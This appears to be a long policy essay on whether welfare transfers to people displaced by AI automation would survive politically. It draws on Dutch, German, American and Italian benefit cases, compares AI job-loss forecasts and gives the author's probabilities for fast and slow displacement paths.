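The cost of repression may also change as automation advances. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that AI could make surveillance cheaper, which would strengthen their conclusion. But repression might become more expensive if more people have nothing to lose. If its cost rose as fast as the cost of redistribution, owners would have no reason to switch to it.

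Few democracies are run entirely for owners or entirely for workers. In Balcázar's *Automation and redistribution*, owners and workers compete for influence through lobbying and campaign contributions, and the level of automation affects how much power each has. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and increased the technology sector's interest in capturing its regulators. Because lobbying is much cheaper and safer than a coup, owners in a rich democracy seem more likely to lobby to hold down the tax on capital, or the growth of a UBI, than to overthrow the government. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that lobbying could prevent a coup by making democracy less expensive for owners.

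The model also leaves out the division between insiders and displaced people, because everyone in it works for the same wage and automation lowers that wage instead of putting anyone out of work. A displaced person has much less to lose from a revolt than a secure worker does. As long as displaced people are too few to win alone, owners could keep the regime safe by paying secure workers well and neglecting everyone else. Repression also needs soldiers and police officers, who are secure workers and may have displaced relatives. Their loyalty would matter less if machines could do their work.

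Governments have responded in both ways. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Mexico, where the state repressed miners who feared displacement, and the American coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, after which the authorities found new ways to compensate workers. Brazil combined repression and compensation in response to land protests in the 1990s. These cases show that governments have a choice, but there are too few cases to show what determines it.

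### When owners' money would ease the conflict

Supporting displaced people would take a surprisingly small share of owners' income. Suppose each displaced person receives 40% of the average wage, funded entirely by a tax on capital income. The table shows the tax rate required at three hypothetical stages of automation, in addition to any taxes on capital that fund other spending.

| Adults displaced | Capital's share of income | Tax rate if only displaced people receive the benefit | Tax rate if every adult receives it |
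|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 7% | 67% |
| 30% | 60% | 11% | 38% |
| 50% | 70% | 17% | 34% |

A benefit paid only to displaced people is affordable throughout partial automation, while the same payment to everyone is unaffordable at first and becomes much easier to fund as profits grow. Early on, capital taxes could therefore realistically fund only the targeted benefit, which secure workers have less reason to defend.

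Tax revenue from capital owners is most likely to ease the conflict between people with jobs and displaced people in a country that can tax AI profits where they arise and that sets by law how the revenue grows and who receives it. AI profits arise in the United States, but it has no such law. Most other countries would first need a tax that reaches foreign AI companies. Without one, they would have to support displaced people mainly by taxing the wages of those who still had jobs, as premise 2 assumes.

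## Four cases in which many working-age people lived on transfers

Several rich countries have already supported large numbers of working-age people who had no work. In surveys, high unemployment hardly changed opinion about benefits. These countries' records are a useful check on that finding because governments, unlike survey respondents, have to find the money. Dutch disability insurance and eastern Germany after 1990 are the closest cases to partial automation, since many of the people who lost their jobs in them never worked again. American pandemic benefits and Italy's Citizens' Income lasted only a few years.

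### Disability insurance in the Netherlands

When the Netherlands introduced disability insurance for employees in 1967, it expected about 20,000 people to claim. By 1985 there were 764,000 claimants (de Vos, Kapteyn and Kalwij, 2012, *Disability Insurance and Labor Market Exit Routes of Older Workers*). The share of insured workers on the benefit rose from 4% in the late 1960s to about 12% in the mid-1980s (Koning and Lindeboom, 2015, *The Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment in the Netherlands*).

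Poor health explains little of this growth, since De Vos and colleagues found hardly any relationship between the population's health and the number of claimants. The benefit at first replaced 80% of lost earnings and could last until age 65, and claimants didn't have to look for work. It also gave employers a cheap way to shed staff, because a firm that dismissed an older worker could owe three or four years' pay but avoided this cost if the worker moved onto disability insurance. Koning and Lindeboom cite a study of medical information from the 1980s which estimated that 33% to 51% of recipients were really unemployed. They also cite the view that the scheme helped the country move from industry to services by making mass layoffs easier.

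The case resembles automation in that whole industries permanently needed fewer people. But the recipients had a medical diagnosis and usually a work record, both of which make people seem more deserving. Any employee could fall ill, so insiders also had a selfish reason to defend the scheme.

Payroll contributions funded the benefit. In 1985 the government cut the benefit from 80% to 70% of lost earnings for both existing and new claimants. The number of claimants kept rising and passed 900,000 in 1991, according to Eurofound's *Occupational disability*. That July a coalition of Christian Democrats and Labour announced that people under 50 would get the full benefit for only a limited time, even if they were already receiving it.

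Unions brought nearly a million people onto the streets, according to *De wao-crisis* (2017), from the Labour Party's think tank, the Wiardi Beckman Stichting. Labour lost more than 12,000 of its 91,000 members that year. Its leader, Wim Kok, staked his leadership on a softened version of the plan, and over 80% of a special party congress backed him.

Under the softened plan, the government would freeze the benefits of existing claimants under 50 until they matched those of new claimants. *Consensuspolitiek in Nederland* (Heine 2019) describes how this plan also failed. Labour's members of parliament and the largest opposition party, the free-market VVD, both refused to cut existing benefits. The government still had to save money, so the cuts fell on new claimants. The minister for social affairs, Bert de Vries, warned that future workers would spend many years paying for current claimants'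 generous benefits while having much weaker rights themselves.

Under the old rules, a claimant who was fully disabled at 35 and had earned twice the minimum wage would have received 70% of that pay until 65. Under the new rules, the benefit fell to about 49% of that pay after a short initial period. The Christian Democrats, Labour and three small right-wing parties passed the law in January 1993. The VVD voted against it because it saved too little.

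Existing claimants under 50 did have to undergo new medical examinations, which removed many of them from the rolls. But the government stopped the examinations after two years because they were politically unsustainable. Employees soon used private insurance and supplements in collective agreements to regain most of what the law had taken from them. People without an employer had no such agreement.

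The two governing parties fell from a combined 103 of 150 seats to 71 in the 1994 election (Andeweg 1994). Labour lost 12 seats, and the Wiardi Beckman Stichting considers the disability cuts one of the causes. But the results give little sign that voters turned to parties that would protect benefits. The VVD had wanted larger savings, yet it gained eight seats, according to the seat table in *Kernenergie in de verkiezingsprogramma's* (1994), from the archive Kernenergie in Nederland. The Socialist Party entered parliament with two seats and GreenLeft lost one, so the parties to Labour's left gained only one seat between them. The Christian Democrats lost 20 seats, which Heine attributes largely to their internal quarrels.

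Labour then formed a government with the VVD and the centrist D66. According to Heine, the three parties agreed not to change the level or duration of unemployment and disability benefits until halfway through the term. In return, Labour gave up the link between benefits and wages. The government could therefore let benefits fall relative to wages while keeping its promise not to cut them.

By about 2000 the number of claimants was again close to a million. The lasting fall came only after the government made it expensive for employers to send people into the scheme. From 1996 firms had to pay their sick employees for a year, and from 2004 for two years. From 1998 firms' disability contributions depended partly on how many of their former staff were claiming. Koning and Lindeboom conclude that these incentives and stricter screening reduced the number of new claimants, while changes in the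 level and duration of benefits mattered less. By 2012 the share of insured workers on the benefit had fallen to 7.2%.

Some of this fall came from people losing access to benefits, which left more people in poor health with neither a job nor a disability benefit. Under a new law in 2006, people whom doctors judged fully and permanently disabled received a slightly higher benefit of 75% of former earnings, while other claimants received less generous support.

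### Eastern Germany after 1990

Eastern Germany lost jobs much faster. In July 1990 it adopted the West German mark, which made its exports far more expensive, and its outdated factories had to compete with western ones. By 1993 about a third of its jobs had disappeared, according to *Trotz Rückgang arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen Stabilisierung der Beschäftigungslage in Ostdeutschland* (2010), an article from the Halle Institute for Economic Research.

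At the end of 1991, government schemes kept nearly two million eastern Germans out of unemployment, and about another million were registered as unemployed (Wolfinger and Brinkmann, 1996, *Arbeitsmarktpolitik zur Unterstützung des Transformationsprozesses in Ostdeutschland*). Together, the two groups equalled about three in ten of the people who had worked there before the collapse. Some of them received cash and did little or no work. The state paid short-time benefit to people whose firms had no work for them, and early retirement removed most people over 55 from the labour market, often against their wishes. Others were in training or publicly funded jobs.

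The support came quickly because West Germany extended its existing welfare system to the east. Western voters had to pay for it, but they never had to decide, year by year, how much each unemployed easterner should get. Blaschke, Buttler and colleagues (1992) estimated that western public budgets sent about 400 billion marks east in 1991 and 1992, and that only a small part of this went into investment. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn puts the net transfer of public money over the following years at more than a trillion marks. The national debt grew by about the same amount, so later taxpayers bore a large part of the cost.

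Workers also paid through social insurance. Streeck and Trampusch (2005), in *Economic Reform and the Political Economy of the German Welfare State*, report that total contributions rose from 35.5% of gross wages in 1990 to 42.1% in 1998. Unification accounted for about three percentage points of the increase. On a gross wage of 3,000 marks a month, that came to 90 marks, shared between the worker and the employer. As assumed in premise 2, people with jobs bore a visible charge, but it was small for each worker because westerners outnumbered easterners by about four to one.

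The special schemes shrank well before employment recovered. By the end of 1995 they kept only 800,000 people out of unemployment, while more than a million remained registered as unemployed. Employment had risen only from 6.2 million to 6.4 million in two years. Wolfinger and Brinkmann attribute the decline in the schemes to the expiry of special rules, changes in the law and tight budgets. But the decline overstates the loss of support, because the number of people in early retirement fell by more than 450,000 between 1993 and 1995, and many of those who left had presumably moved to ordinary pensions.

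The largest permanent cut came in 2005. Until then, people who had used up their unemployment insurance could receive unemployment assistance, which was means-tested but tied to their former pay and had no time limit. The Hartz IV reform merged it with social assistance into a flat-rate benefit, for existing claimants as well as new ones. Those who had earned good wages usually lost the most, while some of the poorest gained a little.

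Germany had many claimants when it adopted the Hartz IV reform. In July 2004 it had about 4.4 million registered unemployed people, half of them on unemployment assistance, and only 300,000 registered vacancies (Eurofound, *Major protests against cuts in unemployment assistance*, 2004). A government of Social Democrats and Greens proposed the reform, but it needed the consent of the upper house, where the opposition had a majority. Most union leaders rejected at least parts of the wider Agenda 2010 programme, while employers generally supported it (Eurofound, *Lower house approves key elements of Agenda 2010 reforms*, 2003). The upper house passed Hartz IV in July 2004, although the eastern states voted against it or abstained (*"Monday Demonstration" against Hartz IV Reforms in Rostock*, 2004).

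Easterners protested every Monday from August to October, and some people with jobs began to realise what they could lose. *Popular Outrage against Cuts in Unemployment Benefits* (2004) describes how the protests also revived the PDS, an eastern post-communist party that had won only 4% of the national vote in 2002. With western allies it won 8.7% in 2005, while the Social Democrats lost about four points. The reform survived, although in 2008 a coalition that included the Social Democrats lengthened older workers' entitlement to unemployment insurance, which an earlier part of the programme had shortened. This restored some of the protection that people with long work records had lost, but unemployment assistance did not return.

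Eastern Germany is probably the closest parallel to rapid automation. Competent workers lost their jobs because their work had lost its value, and nobody could sensibly blame them. However, they were fellow citizens in a newly reunited country, and most politicians expected the east to catch up. Easterners could also move or commute to jobs in the west, an option that people displaced by software might not have.

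### American pandemic benefits

In March 2020 the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a relief law that added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. It also covered self-employed and gig workers, whom ordinary unemployment insurance excluded. By summer the official count of claims had passed 30 million, equivalent to about 15% of working-age Americans, although double counting inflated that figure.

Many unemployed Americans received more in benefits during the pandemic than they had earned at work. *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates during the Pandemic* (Ganong, Noel and Vavra, 2020) calculated that the median eligible worker could get 145% of lost wages, and that 76% of eligible workers could get more than 100%. Benefits were therefore much higher relative to wages than in any rich country's normal system. Employed workers paid nothing extra at the time, because the federal government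 borrowed the money.

The $600 supplement ended after four months, when unemployment was still above 10%. House Democrats had passed an extension, but the Republican Senate did not agree to it. Congress restored $300 a week in December 2020, and in March 2021 Democrats extended it to early September with no Republican votes. The governors of 26 states, all but one of them Republican, then announced that they would end some or all of the federal benefits early. They argued that the payments discouraged people from taking jobs while employers were short of staff.

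Ending the benefits raised employment, but by far too little to replace the lost income. *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Coombs, Dube and colleagues, 2021) compared states that ended the benefits early with states that did not. Among people receiving benefits in April 2021, early withdrawal reduced the share on benefits by 35 percentage points and raised the share in work by 4.4 points. On average, these recipients lost $278 a week in benefits and gained $14 a week in earnings.

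Federal borrowing paid for the benefits in every state, so the cost to workers with secure jobs can't easily explain the withdrawal. The governors' argument depended on job vacancies, and unemployment had fallen below 6% by then. This is the weakest parallel to automation, because nearly everyone expected the jobs to return and most did. It mainly shows how much an expiry date matters, since the payments would end unless supporters won a new majority each time.

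### Italy's Citizens' Income

Italy's Citizens' Income was a means-tested benefit for poor households, though its name suggests a universal basic income. The Five Star Movement, a populist party, promised it before the 2018 election and won about a third of the national vote. In Campania and Sicily, two southern regions with high unemployment, it won nearly half. Its coalition with the right-wing League began payments in April 2019.

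A single person without income who rented a home could receive up to €780 a month. Adults who could work had to sign up for job search or training, but they didn't need a record of past employment. In 2021 about 3.9 million people, including children, lived in households that received the benefit for at least one month. This was some 7% of the population, and around two-thirds of them lived in the South and the islands. The state funded the benefit from its general budget, so taxpayers in the richer North paid much of the cost.

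Giorgia Meloni's right-wing coalition campaigned against the benefit and won the September 2022 election. The Five Star Movement, which defended it, fell to about 15% nationally but was still the largest party in most of the South. The new government's first budget limited payments in 2023 to seven months for people it classed as able to work, and abolished the scheme from 2024. In late July 2023, about 169,000 households received a text message telling them their payments had stopped.

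The government judged ability to work largely by a person's household. Adults under 60 generally counted as employable if they did not live with a child, a disabled person or an older person, even in towns with hardly any jobs. Some could instead claim €350 a month for up to a year while in training. Households with children, older people or disabled people could move to a new means-tested benefit.

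Of the four cases, the Citizens' Income is the closest to a transfer for graduates whom no firm has hired, because recipients didn't need to have paid contributions. It reached a smaller share of people than partial automation might displace, and low demand for labour in the South had little to do with machines. But such graduates would fare badly under the 2023 rule, because a healthy 25-year-old who lives alone would count as able to work even if no employer wanted to hire them.

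### When the cuts came and who bore them

| Case | People supported at the peak | Who paid | Main cuts | Who lost most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch disability insurance | About 12% of insured workers | Contributions on wages | 1985, 1993, 2002 to 2006 | New claimants in 1993, people judged partly able to work in 2006 |
| Eastern Germany | About three in ten of the former workforce, including people on job schemes | Mostly western taxpayers and contributors, partly through debt | 1992 to 1995, 2005 | Long-term unemployed people who had earned good wages |
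| US pandemic benefits | Up to about 15% of working-age people | Federal borrowing | July 2020, June to September 2021 | Everyone still claiming |
| Italy's Citizens' Income | About 7% of the population, including children | General taxation | 2023 | Adults classed as able to work |

Premise 2 implies that governments should cut transfers when claimants are numerous and expensive. The Dutch government did so in the early 1990s and the German government in 2005. Politicians in both countries pointed to the cost, much of which people with jobs paid through deductions from their wages. But the Netherlands first lowered the rate of its disability benefit 18 years after introducing it, and Germany kept unemployment assistance for 15 years after unification. Large groups can evidently live on transfers for more than a decade before a majority supports permanent cuts.

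In the United States in 2021 and in Italy, governments withdrew support when unemployment was falling. Fewer people needed help, but those who still did were easier to portray as unwilling to work. Partial automation could expose displaced people to both dangers at once, because there might be many of them while some employers were still short of staff.

Governments more often distinguished between people who could work and people who couldn't than between existing and new claimants. Fully disabled people kept generous support in the Netherlands after 2006, and Italian families with children could still claim. The Dutch law of 1993 did protect existing claimants at the expense of new ones, because no majority would cut benefits that people were already receiving. But Hartz IV, the Italian reform and the Dutch cut of 1985 all reduced support for existing claimants.

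Most people displaced by automation would be healthy adults. Medical and family tests assess whether a person is fit and free to work, and automation would take away jobs without changing either. Unless governments also tested whether suitable jobs exist, displaced people would fall into the category that lost most.

The votes are also discouraging. Social democrats led or joined the governments that made the two deepest permanent cuts, in 1993 and 2005, with support from parties to their right. The social democrats lost votes afterwards, but no later majority reversed the main cuts. A large party supported southern Italians, but the rest of the country outvoted them.

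### Whether universal schemes last longer

People often argue that a benefit for everyone is safer than one only for the poor, because the middle class will defend it. The classic evidence is Korpi and Palme's *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998), which used data on 11 rich countries from around 1985 and found that countries that targeted benefits more strictly at the poor tended to reduce inequality less.

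Korpi and Palme's explanation was that targeting shrinks the budget. If a country spends 5% of national income on transfers and gives 80% of the money to the poorest third, that third receives 4% of national income. If a country spends 20% and gives the poorest third only 40% of the money, they receive 8%. Korpi and Palme argued that voters accept the larger budget because many more of them benefit from it.

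Later tests gave mixed results. *The Paradox of Redistribution Revisited* (Marx, Salanauskaite and Verbist, 2013) found that the relationship had largely disappeared in newer data, partly because countries such as Denmark combined strong targeting with large budgets. *The Case for Welfare State Universalism* (Jacques and Noël, 2018) defended the original claim, finding that more universal systems still redistributed more. It measured universalism by how little a country relied on means-tested and private benefits.

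These studies compare how much countries redistribute, not whether a given scheme survives. Paul Pierson examined survival more directly in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994). He studied cuts under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher and found that universal programmes did not consistently do better than targeted ones. Robert Greenstein (2022) reached a similar conclusion about the United States. Several targeted programmes there grew substantially over the past few decades, but they mostly provided health care or food, or topped up workers' earnings, while cash programmes for poor adults without work did badly.

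Contributory schemes lasted longest in the four cases. Dutch disability insurance survived every reform, though in a much stricter form, and German politicians restored part of older workers' unemployment insurance. Italy's targeted benefit lasted less than five years. The comparison is imperfect because Dutch employers also found disability insurance useful and the American supplement was meant to be temporary. But it suggests that voters defend benefits they have paid for and may need, and graduates who never find a job would not have paid contributions.

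None of the four schemes was universal, but in the second half of 2021 the United States paid a monthly child benefit to nearly all families, covering about 61 million children. Although it reached most families, it lapsed after six payments because the Senate didn't renew it. Alaska has paid an annual dividend from its oil fund to nearly every resident since 1982. But in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help balance the budget, and politicians have since set its size each year in budget negotiations instead of following the old formula.

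Korpi and Palme's finding offers limited reassurance to supporters of UBI for another reason. The two researchers favoured systems that covered everyone but paid higher benefits to people who had earned more. They thought a low flat rate would lead better-off people to buy private insurance and lose interest in the public scheme. During partial automation, a modest UBI might matter as little to a well-paid insider as a flat-rate pension does now.

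Four hand-picked cases can't show how often governments cut transfers to large groups, and countries that kept paying attract less attention. South Africa is one that kept paying. In May 2020 it introduced an emergency grant of 350 rand a month for working-age adults with almost no income. The government extended the grant repeatedly after the pandemic, with unemployment above 30% and roughly a fifth of working-age people receiving it. Mass joblessness helped to keep the grant going. But the government raised it only once in the first four years, to 370 rand in April 2024, by which time it bought about 15% less than at the start.

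## A forecast by share of people displaced

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs mostly cover the United States, where unemployment is only 4.0%. According to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), 61.8% of adults were working or looking for work in November 2026. Mainstream forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expect little change, with unemployment at 4.2% to 4.3% until mid-2027.

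### What forecasters expect from AI

The broadest survey of experts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 leading economists. On average, they gave a 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms all software engineers and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected unemployment of only about 6% in 2030.

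But the unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work. Under rapid progress, the same economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. The institute attributes about half of the fall by 2050, or 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists were very unsure, with an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for 2050. AI has advanced quickly since February 2026, so they might now think the rapid scenario is more likely.

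Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been much more pessimistic. He thought AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% (Morris, 2025; Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg also describes how his position has shifted since. In May 2026, Amodei suggested that automating 90% of a job could make people far more productive at the other 10%. A month later, he was again warning of large and lasting job losses.

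Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment had not yet worsened more for people whose tasks Anthropic's AI often automates than for other workers. But firms had become slower to hire young people for the jobs most exposed to AI.

McCrory also worked on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper that models modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030. It gives no probabilities for these scenarios. US unemployment reaches 3.9%, 4.6% and 11.9% respectively. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If pay for cognitive work instead fell at once to whatever level kept people employed, overall unemployment would be only 3.1%, but cognitive workers would earn 42% less than they would have without AI.

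Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* pools predictions from a large online community. Its median forecast is that US employment will be 0.5% below its 2025 level in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. Its forecasters expect unemployment among new graduates to nearly double by 2035. They also expect poorer households' benefits to keep up with basic needs while richer households pull ahead, which would mean a steady real benefit and a falling relative benefit.

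The table converts these forecasts into rough shares of working-age Americans displaced by AI, assuming a working-age population of 200 million. It counts everyone out of work because of AI at the time, including people who would later find another job, so it probably overstates lasting displacement.

| Forecast | Year | Prediction | Share displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, rapid progress | 2030 | 6% unemployment, 59.1% of adults in the labour force | 3% to 5% |
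| Economists, rapid progress | 2050 | 55% of adults in the labour force | 5% |
| Economists, low end of their range | 2050 | 45.5% of adults in the labour force | 18% |
| Metaculus | 2035 | Employment down 4%, instead of up 3% as official projections suggest | 6% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 2030 | 11.9% unemployment | 7% |
| Amodei | By 2030 | 10% to 20% unemployment | 5% to 14% |

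So even Amodei's warning implies that AI would displace at most about one working-age American in seven by 2030. Only the low end of the economists' range for 2050 implies displacement above 15%. Partial automation could displace a much larger share, but published forecasts offer little guidance on when.

### When a backlash might begin

The political scientist Andy Hall conjectures in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) that a populist backlash will start once unemployment has risen by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. He counts it as a backlash only if people demand specific, punitive policies. Americans already dislike AI, but in an April 2026 Fox News poll, no more than 1% named it the most important issue.

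The two-point figure comes from research on elections. In recent presidential elections, a one-point rise in unemployment has been associated with the governing party losing about one point of the vote. Donald Trump might therefore have lost the 2024 election after a two-point rise if his party had been in office. Hall expects the effect to extend well beyond people who lose their jobs, because voters judge the economy partly by how their neighbours and people like themselves are doing. A secure worker whose adult child can't find a first job may also change sides.

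Hall admits that the threshold is arbitrary. The election was so close that a shift of one point from Trump to Kamala Harris would have reversed the result, but a shift of three or four points might not reverse a landslide. The estimates also come from periods when unemployment rose as the economy weakened. If AI made the economy boom while jobs disappeared, voters who were doing well might be less inclined to punish the government.

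A backlash might not help displaced people either. Hall expects voters to demand bans on AI in some industries, a right for workers to refuse automation, and much higher taxes on AI companies, but only the taxes could pay for transfers.

Unemployment may also be the wrong measure, because many people could be displaced without it crossing Hall's threshold. To cross that threshold, the rate would have to rise from 4.0% to 6%, the level that economists expect under rapid progress. The US labour force shrank by a million people in the year to November 2026, as Rainey reported, yet unemployment fell that month. Even if all those people had counted as unemployed, the rate would have been only about 4.6%.

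### Fast and slow displacement

The forecasts and probabilities from here on are the author's judgement. They are for a typical rich democracy where displacement goes beyond 5% of working-age people, and they compare two ways this could happen.

On the fast path, AI replaces workers in many occupations at once, and displacement rises from 5% to 25% in less than ten years. On the slow path, firms keep most of their staff but hire few newcomers. If working lives last 45 years and a third of each new age group never finds lasting work, the displaced share passes 5% after about 7 years, 15% after 20 and 25% after 34. It stops at a third after 45 years, when the last people hired under the old conditions have retired. Slow displacement could therefore last for generations without displaced people becoming a majority.

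According to the formula derived earlier, the relative benefit an employed voter wants depends on the voter's own risk of displacement compared with the share of people already displaced. Suppose the share displaced is about to rise from 10% to 25%. If everyone newly displaced has a job today, 15 of every 90 workers will lose their jobs, a risk of 17%. If four-fifths of the newly displaced are young people whom firms never hire, only 3 of every 90 workers will lose their jobs, a risk of 3%.

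The table extends this example to later increases, from 25% to 50% and from 50% to 75%. It assumes that workers perceive only half their real risk, since most people think their own job is safer than other people's. It also assumes risk aversion of 2 and no capital taxes.

| Displaced now | Path | Workers' real risk | Risk they perceive | Relative benefit they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fast | 17% | 8% | 90% |
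| 10% | Slow | 3% | 2% | 39% |
| 25% | Fast | 33% | 17% | 77% |
| 25% | Slow | 7% | 3% | 32% |
| 50% | Fast | 50% | 25% | 58% |
| 50% | Slow | 10% | 5% | 23% |

With the same number of people to support, workers on the slow path want to give each person less than half as much as workers on the fast path do. If the relative benefit starts at 40%, as in the invented country, selfish workers on the fast path would want to raise it at every level of displacement shown. Selfish workers on the slow path would want to leave it roughly unchanged at first and then cut it.

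The best reason to doubt this result is that the young people whom firms don't hire have parents who vote. For example, a worker on the slow path when 10% are displaced might have a child with a one-in-three chance of never finding work. If the worker gives the child's prospects a fifth of the weight, the worker wants a relative benefit of about 88%, almost as much as on the fast path.

Concern for children could therefore remove most of the difference between the two paths. It would matter less to workers without young adult children, and well-off parents might rather support their own child than pay taxes to support everyone's. But if most parents of young adults came to see transfers as insurance for their own family, the slow path would be much less dangerous than the formula suggests.

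### Four stages of displacement

The table gives the most likely alignment in each stage and the direction in which each measure would move during it.

| Share displaced | Path | Likely alignment | Opinion | Relative benefit | Real benefit | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Both | No firm coalition over transfers | Steady | Slightly down | Steady | Slightly narrower |
| 5% to 15% | Fast | Workers against automation | Up | Up | Up | Wider |
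| 5% to 15% | Slow | Secure workers with capital owners | Steady | Down | Steady | Narrower |
| 15% to 40% | Fast | Workers and displaced people against owners | Steady | Down from its peak | Down from its peak | Narrower |
| 15% to 40% | Slow | Secure workers with owners, and pensioners decide | Down | Down | Steady or slightly down | Narrower |
| Above 40% | Both | Displaced people with a minority of workers | Up | Up | Up | Wider |

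The share of people displaced in the United States is probably still well below 5%. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that only 5% of US workers think AI will be capable of doing four-fifths or more of their job by 2030, compared with more than half of Anthropic's staff. The average worker therefore probably sees at most a few per cent risk of never working again.

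With so few people displaced, politicians can talk mainly about jobs. Democrats are about to take control of Congress, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Xinhua, expects them to propose job incentives and more education and training. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contains similar proposals for roughly 5% unemployment, including training grants, wage insurance and incentives for firms that keep their workers. None of these would give a lasting income to a graduate who never finds a job.

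Between 5% and 15%, the forecasts for fast and slow displacement differ. Fast displacement would be hard to miss, and the average worker might see an 8% risk of lasting displacement. Workers would probably ask for limits on automation first. But a government that can borrow could also easily pay emergency benefits, as the United States did in 2020. Expanded unemployment insurance, which Anthropic makes its priority at 10% unemployment, would suit people who had recently lost a job.

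On the slow path, the same number of displaced people might barely affect the unemployment rate. Many of those displaced would be in their twenties and living with their parents, and the average worker would see a risk of only about 2%. Secure workers could then join capital owners in supporting tax cuts, as in Sweden after 2006. Expert advice may not change this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 72% of economists supported retraining but only 37% supported a UBI, compared with 48% of the public.

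Fast displacement could also divide workers in this range. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive occupations are 34% higher in 2030 than they would have been without AI, because those workers have become comparatively scarce. With normal wage growth added, these workers would earn roughly 40% more than in mid-2026. If benefits rose only with prices, a benefit that was worth 40% of their pay in mid-2026 would be worth less than 30% by 2030.

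Transfers of about 9% of GDP would give cognitive workers as much income as they would have had without AI. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy could afford it, since GDP would be about a third larger than without AI. But nearly all of the gain would go to capital owners, and electricians and construction workers who had just had the best pay rises of their lives might see little reason to demand transfers for accountants who had lost their jobs.

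Between 15% and 40% displacement, governments on the fast path could no longer treat the problem as temporary. They would have to raise taxes or let emergency benefits expire. The average worker would see a risk of about 17%, a strong reason to side with displaced people against capital owners. At 25% displacement and the turnout rates assumed earlier, displaced people would need the support of 38% of employed voters, which seems achievable. Displaced people would probably keep more than they had before the crisis, unless the country couldn't tax AI profits.

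The slow path is most dangerous in this range. Supporting displaced people would already be expensive, but the average worker would face a risk of only about 3%, and many claimants would never have paid contributions. People who have never worked may also be less likely to vote. If turnout among displaced people were 35% instead of 50%, they would need the support of 42% of employed voters at 25% displacement. Pensioners could supply the missing votes or help workers with secure jobs block an increase, and it is hard to predict which.

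The balance shifts quickly once more than 40% of people are displaced. Displaced people then need support from only 26% of employed voters, or 33% if turnout among the displaced is 35%. Transfers should recover as long as votes still determine policy and owners don't resist by force. Workers would see a risk of about 25% on the fast path and 5% on the slow one, but their views would matter less. Anthropic reserves basic income and public wealth funds for a period of unprecedented unemployment. On the slow path, a government that waited for such a period might leave displaced people without a permanent income for decades.

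### How likely each kind of erosion is

These probabilities are for changes between the point at which 5% of working-age people are displaced and the point at which 25% are. Erosion means that the measure is lower at the later point, even if it rose in between. The two benefit measures cover displaced people who qualify for transfers, and access is the share of displaced people who qualify.

| What falls | Fast path | Slow path |
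|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who favour generous transfers | 20% | 45% |
| Relative benefit | 50% | 85% |
| Real benefit | 35% | 40% |
| Access | 35% | 75% |

Public support for transfers is least likely to fall on the fast path, because voters would see competent people lose their jobs and fear for their own. Past recessions didn't turn the public against unemployed people, and fast displacement would be a much larger shock. On the slow path, support is about as likely to fall as to hold. Voters may feel they owe nothing to people who have never worked, but those people's parents will feel otherwise.

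The probability for the relative benefit is high on the slow path mostly because displacement takes about 27 years to rise from 5% to 25%. If wages grew just 1% a year faster than benefits, a relative benefit of 40% would fall to 31% over that period. To prevent this, governments would have to tie benefits to wages and keep the link, or repeatedly vote for increases. The fast path leaves less time for this decline, and emergency increases might partly survive.

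The two paths put the real benefit at nearly equal risk, but for different reasons. Fast displacement would multiply the number of claimants by five before wages and taxes could catch up. Slow displacement gives the economy time to grow, so an unchanged tax could pay each claimant more than it would on the fast path. But it also gives voters time to lose patience, as the Dutch and German cases suggest.

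Access depends mainly on who is displaced. On the fast path, most displaced people have work records, and governments have extended insurance in emergencies before. On the slow path, a growing share have never worked and wouldn't qualify under existing rules. Work requirements would exclude others, since young and healthy people are the easiest to classify as able to work.

So far the evidence fits the slow path better, because the clearest sign of AI in the US labour market is weak hiring of young people. If displacement passes 15%, there is perhaps a 60% chance that it gets there slowly. AI is improving too quickly to justify more confidence.

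### Signs that would change the forecast

A change in how long benefits last would be the most informative sign. If a country paid unemployment benefits for as long as no suitable job existed, including to people without a work record, the probability that access erodes on the slow path would fall from 75% to about 40%. New time limits would raise that probability. So would expiry dates on emergency benefits, because supporters would have to win another vote to extend them.

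Whether a work requirement takes account of vacancies matters more than how strict it sounds. A requirement that excuses people where employers aren't hiring would do displaced people little harm, but one that tests only health and family circumstances, like Italy's in 2023, would exclude most of them.

On the slow path, a law that tied benefits to wages would lower the probability of a falling relative benefit from 85% to about 55%. The probability would stay that high because governments can abandon such a link when it becomes expensive, as the Dutch parties did in 1994.

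Turnout would show whether displaced people are gaining influence. If unemployed Americans voted as often as employed ones in 2028, parties would have more reason to compete for displaced people's votes. Turnout among people in their twenties who have never had a steady job would be even more informative, but official surveys rarely report it separately.

A rise in the share of transfers funded from capital is easier to misread. It would lower the cost to workers, but the forecast for displaced people would improve much more if a law also fixed how the money was divided.

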